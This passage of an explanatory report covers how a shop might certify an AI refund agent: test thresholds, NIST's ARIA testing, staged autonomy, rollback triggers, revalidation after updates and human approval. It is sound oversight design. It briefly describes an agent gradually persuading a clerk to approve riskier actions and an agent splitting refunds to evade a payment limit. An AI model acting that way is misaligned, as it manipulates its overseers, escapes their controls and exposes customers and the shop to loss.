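A single pass mark also treats serious and minor failures alike. An agent that passes 96 of 100 scenarios is approved even if its four failures are payments to fraudsters. And passing 95 of 100 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. A better rule would allow no failures on the most serious scenarios, set a separate limit for minor ones, and apply each limit to the upper bound on the failure rate.

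### Testing one application in three ways

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, tests each application in three ways. Model tests check whether it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field tests, people use it much as they normally would.

Combining model tests, red teaming and field tests can reveal why an application fails. Suppose the refund agent follows the policy in model tests and withstands red teaming, but customers in a field test misunderstand its answers. The shop would have to change how the agent explains itself, because more test questions about the policy wouldn't help.

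ARIA's pilot used chat applications for tasks such as discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and providing travel information. None of these tasks involves moving money or changing a live system, so the pilot is a useful model for combining tests but does not provide a threshold for when an agent may act alone.

### A staged decision for the refund agent

With no calibrated threshold to borrow, the shop has to set its own. Suppose it wants the agent eventually to pay refunds of up to $100 for undisputed faults without a clerk. It could grant the permission in stages (the numbers are illustrative):

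| Setting | What it must show | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No payment to an unverified customer in 299 different scenarios, and similar results when staff play the customer | Enter the testbed |
| Testbed | The software blocks every forbidden action, and a dropped connection never causes a second payment | Read live requests without acting |
| Replay and shadow running | A second clerk, who doesn't know who made each decision, finds no more errors in the agent's decisions than in the staff's | Propose refunds to a clerk |
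| Pilot with approval | No serious error in 299 proposals of up to $20, and the clerk catches most errors that the shop has planted | Pay up to $20 alone |
| Pilot without approval up to $20 | Audits find few errors, and 299 proposals between $20 and $100 contain no serious error | Pay up to $100 alone |

In the last stage, the agent pays refunds under $20 alone, while the clerk still approves those between $20 and $100. The approvals protect customers and give the shop evidence about whether to let the agent pay the larger refunds alone too. The small refunds couldn't provide that evidence, because more expensive products may break in different ways and attract more fraud.

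A bound of 1% is still too weak for payments to the wrong customer, which the shop wanted to keep below 0.05%. A cap on total payments can partly compensate by limiting the loss. If the agent may pay out at most $500 a day and an accountant checks the total every evening, a runaway fault costs at most $500 before someone notices, instead of $36,000 an hour.

The shop also has to decide in advance what will move the agent back to a lower level. A single serious event should be enough, such as a payment to an unverified customer or an attempt to split a refund to get around the limit. For minor errors, a rule based on counts avoids overreacting to bad luck. For example, the shop could audit 200 refunds a month and restore approvals if it finds six or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule causes a false alarm about once in five years. The first audit has a 94% chance of catching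 a rise to 5%, but only a slightly better than even chance of catching a rise to 3%.

The shop can move back to less autonomy only if it still has clerks to do the work. If it has reassigned everyone who knows the refund policy, it may keep a faulty agent running because it has no alternative. The plan should therefore name the people who would take over and let them handle some refunds regularly.

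### What does a model update invalidate?

Any change to the agent or its surroundings makes some of the evidence out of date:

| Change | Evidence the shop must renew | Evidence it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Results from simulation, replay, shadow running and the pilot | Tests of limits that software enforces |
| New tool or wider permission | The integration record and tests of forbidden actions | Earlier task results, if a repeated sample gives the same picture |
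| New refund policy | The answer key and every result that depended on it | Tests of dropped connections and payment limits |
| New approval screen or new clerks | The rate at which clerks catch planted errors | The error rate of the agent's proposals before approval |

The proposals differ on how strictly to treat changes made after certification. Under Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, any new version of the model cancels the certificate. The European Union is more flexible about a manufacturer's safety management certificate, which lasts at most three years. The manufacturer reports relevant changes, and the authority decides whether new checks are necessary.

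Cancelling everything when the model changes is safer in theory, but it may discourage an operator from installing an update that fixes a known fault. It can also make strong evidence impossible to collect. At 1,000 refunds a month, the shop needs three months to collect 2,995 live results, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A reasonable compromise is to require the clerk's approval again after a change, replay recent requests with both models, and repeat the pilot stages, starting with the cases where the models' decisions differ. The old results may help the shop choose what to test, but it shouldn't count them among the new model's successes.

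### When approvals become routine

Several of these stages rely on a clerk's approval, which may be a weak safeguard. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have lost interest may approve actions without thinking. They add that an agent with its own aims could exploit this by gradually persuading its user to approve riskier actions. An agent's good record makes the problem worse, because a clerk who has seen 500 correct proposals has little reason to read the next one carefully.

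Anthropic argues in a study of its usage records that people overseeing an agent need to be able to see what it is doing and intervene when it matters, but don't need to approve every action to be effective. On this view, requiring approval of every step may slow the work without making it safer.

Whether this is better depends on how the shop chooses the cases for human attention. Suppose a clerk has one hour a day for 400 proposals from several kinds of customer request. Checking all of them leaves nine seconds each, and the clerk catches 25% of the errors. If the clerk instead spends 90 seconds on each of 40 proposals and catches 90% of the errors among them, the result depends on which 40:

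| How the clerk spends the hour | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| Checks all 400 quickly | 25% |
| Checks 40 chosen at random | 9% |
| Checks the 40 riskiest, which contain 60% of the errors | 54% |

These invented numbers illustrate where the two positions disagree in practice. Selective review beats universal approval only if the shop can predict where the errors will be. The shop has little basis for predicting errors when an agent has little history, so it makes sense to begin with universal approval and use the results to learn which requests are risky. Even later, the shop should review a small random sample of the requests it considers safe, because otherwise it will never discover errors among them.

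The clerk also needs enough time to intervene, which a single-step payment doesn't allow. The shop could hold approved refunds until the evening so a clerk can cancel a wrong one during the day. A delay doesn't help with actions that must take effect immediately, such as freezing a stolen card. For those, the operator must either require approval beforehand or accept whatever the agent does.
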